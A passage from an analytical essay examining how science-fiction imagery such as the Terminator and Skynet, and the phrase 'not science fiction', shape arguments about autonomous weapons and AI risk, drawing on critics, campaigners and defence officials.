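Other critics think the real danger is AI already in use. In Jacobin's interview *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who wants a ban on autonomous weapons, discussed an AI-guided Russian drone that had killed three Ukrainian civilians that summer. Despite the headline, Sparrow described a fairly simple device. People had chosen a petrol station and fired the drone towards it, and the drone recognised the gas tanks and flew into them. Israel's Harpy has long been able to do something similar with enemy radars. Russia's use of such a drone, its widely available chip and the civilian deaths seemed to be new. Sparrow placed autonomous weapons on a scale, from an anti-tank mine that can tell a tank from a tractor to a Terminator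 that chooses its victims. Most of the moral and legal problems lie between these extremes.

*Forget the “killing machine”* (2026), from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, criticises a cover of the German magazine *Der Spiegel* that showed a robot's head, half human face and half metal skull. It argues that the accompanying article used one frightening image for chatbots, drones, fighter jets and Chinese robots, which need different rules. The article also never mentioned "autonomous weapon systems", the term governments have used in UN talks for years. The institute worries more about "creeping dangers", such as credit and policing software that repeats old prejudices, and stresses that people design and use these systems.

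These critics mostly agree with premise 5, since they hold people responsible and do not believe in hostile machines. They sometimes also treat human responsibility as reassuring. The Los Angeles Times column, for example, tells readers to worry about the people behind the machines and not about extinction. But people were responsible for Robodebt and for every nuclear weapon. If people are responsible, somebody could have acted differently, but the result may still be impossible to undo.

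Campaigners against dangerous AI use the films too. Scientific American's *Has AI Already Brought Us the Terminator Future?*, a 2024 opinion piece by the philosopher Tamlyn Hunt, opens with skulls under robot tanks and ends by demanding "no Skynet. Ever." Hunt says that something like the films' future is already happening, and cites drones in Ukraine and targeting software in Gaza. Neither is close to machines that rule the survivors of a nuclear war. Hunt's better argument, which doesn't depend on the films, is that leaders need more time to decide in a nuclear crisis and AI tends to give them less.

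Some of the people building military systems also use science fiction imagery. In 2020 Will Roper, then in charge of buying technology for the US Air Force, joked about renaming a planned network linking sensors and weapons. "I think Skynet is out, as much as I would love doing that," he said, according to The Nation's *The Future of AI Is War*.

### "This is not science fiction" as rhetoric

Defenders of a scenario often insist that it is not, or is no longer, science fiction. That claim provides no evidence, though it implies that some has arrived. The Nation's article states that supercomputers killing humans were "once confined to the realm of science fiction" and are now a distinct possibility. It supports this with real programmes, including a $231 million budget request for the Air Force network. The request is good evidence that the Pentagon wants machines to pass on targets faster,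 but poor evidence that the same network would start a nuclear war, which the article presents as a hypothetical.

The phrase also depends on selective memory. People remember the submarines and Moon flights that novelists described before engineers built them, and forget the time machines and invasions from Mars. A prediction's appearance in a novel is no reason to think it more likely to come true. A speaker who denies that a scenario resembles a film also reminds the audience of the film, which has the effect Yudkowsky described.

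Even careful critics use the phrase "not science fiction." HIIG's article, which criticizes *Der Spiegel* for drama, says of human control over weapons, "This is not science fiction but the subject of ongoing diplomatic negotiations." The phrase does little harm here because readers can check that negotiations are under way, but the sentence would be just as informative without it.

A scenario can be serious even though it is hypothetical, since every accident is hypothetical until it happens. *Big bang, low bar* criticises a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and a *Washington Post* article that called existential risk from AI "purely hypothetical". The worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. An airline would not fly a plane with a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing on each flight.

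This principle has a limit, because someone can always imagine a disaster terrible enough to justify any precaution. Sienicki and Sienicki hold that the quality of the evidence, the plausibility of the causes and the harm from neglecting other dangers still matter. A risk with terrible consequences deserves attention at a lower probability, but its severity does not make a scenario without a mechanism more plausible or make a film evidence for it.
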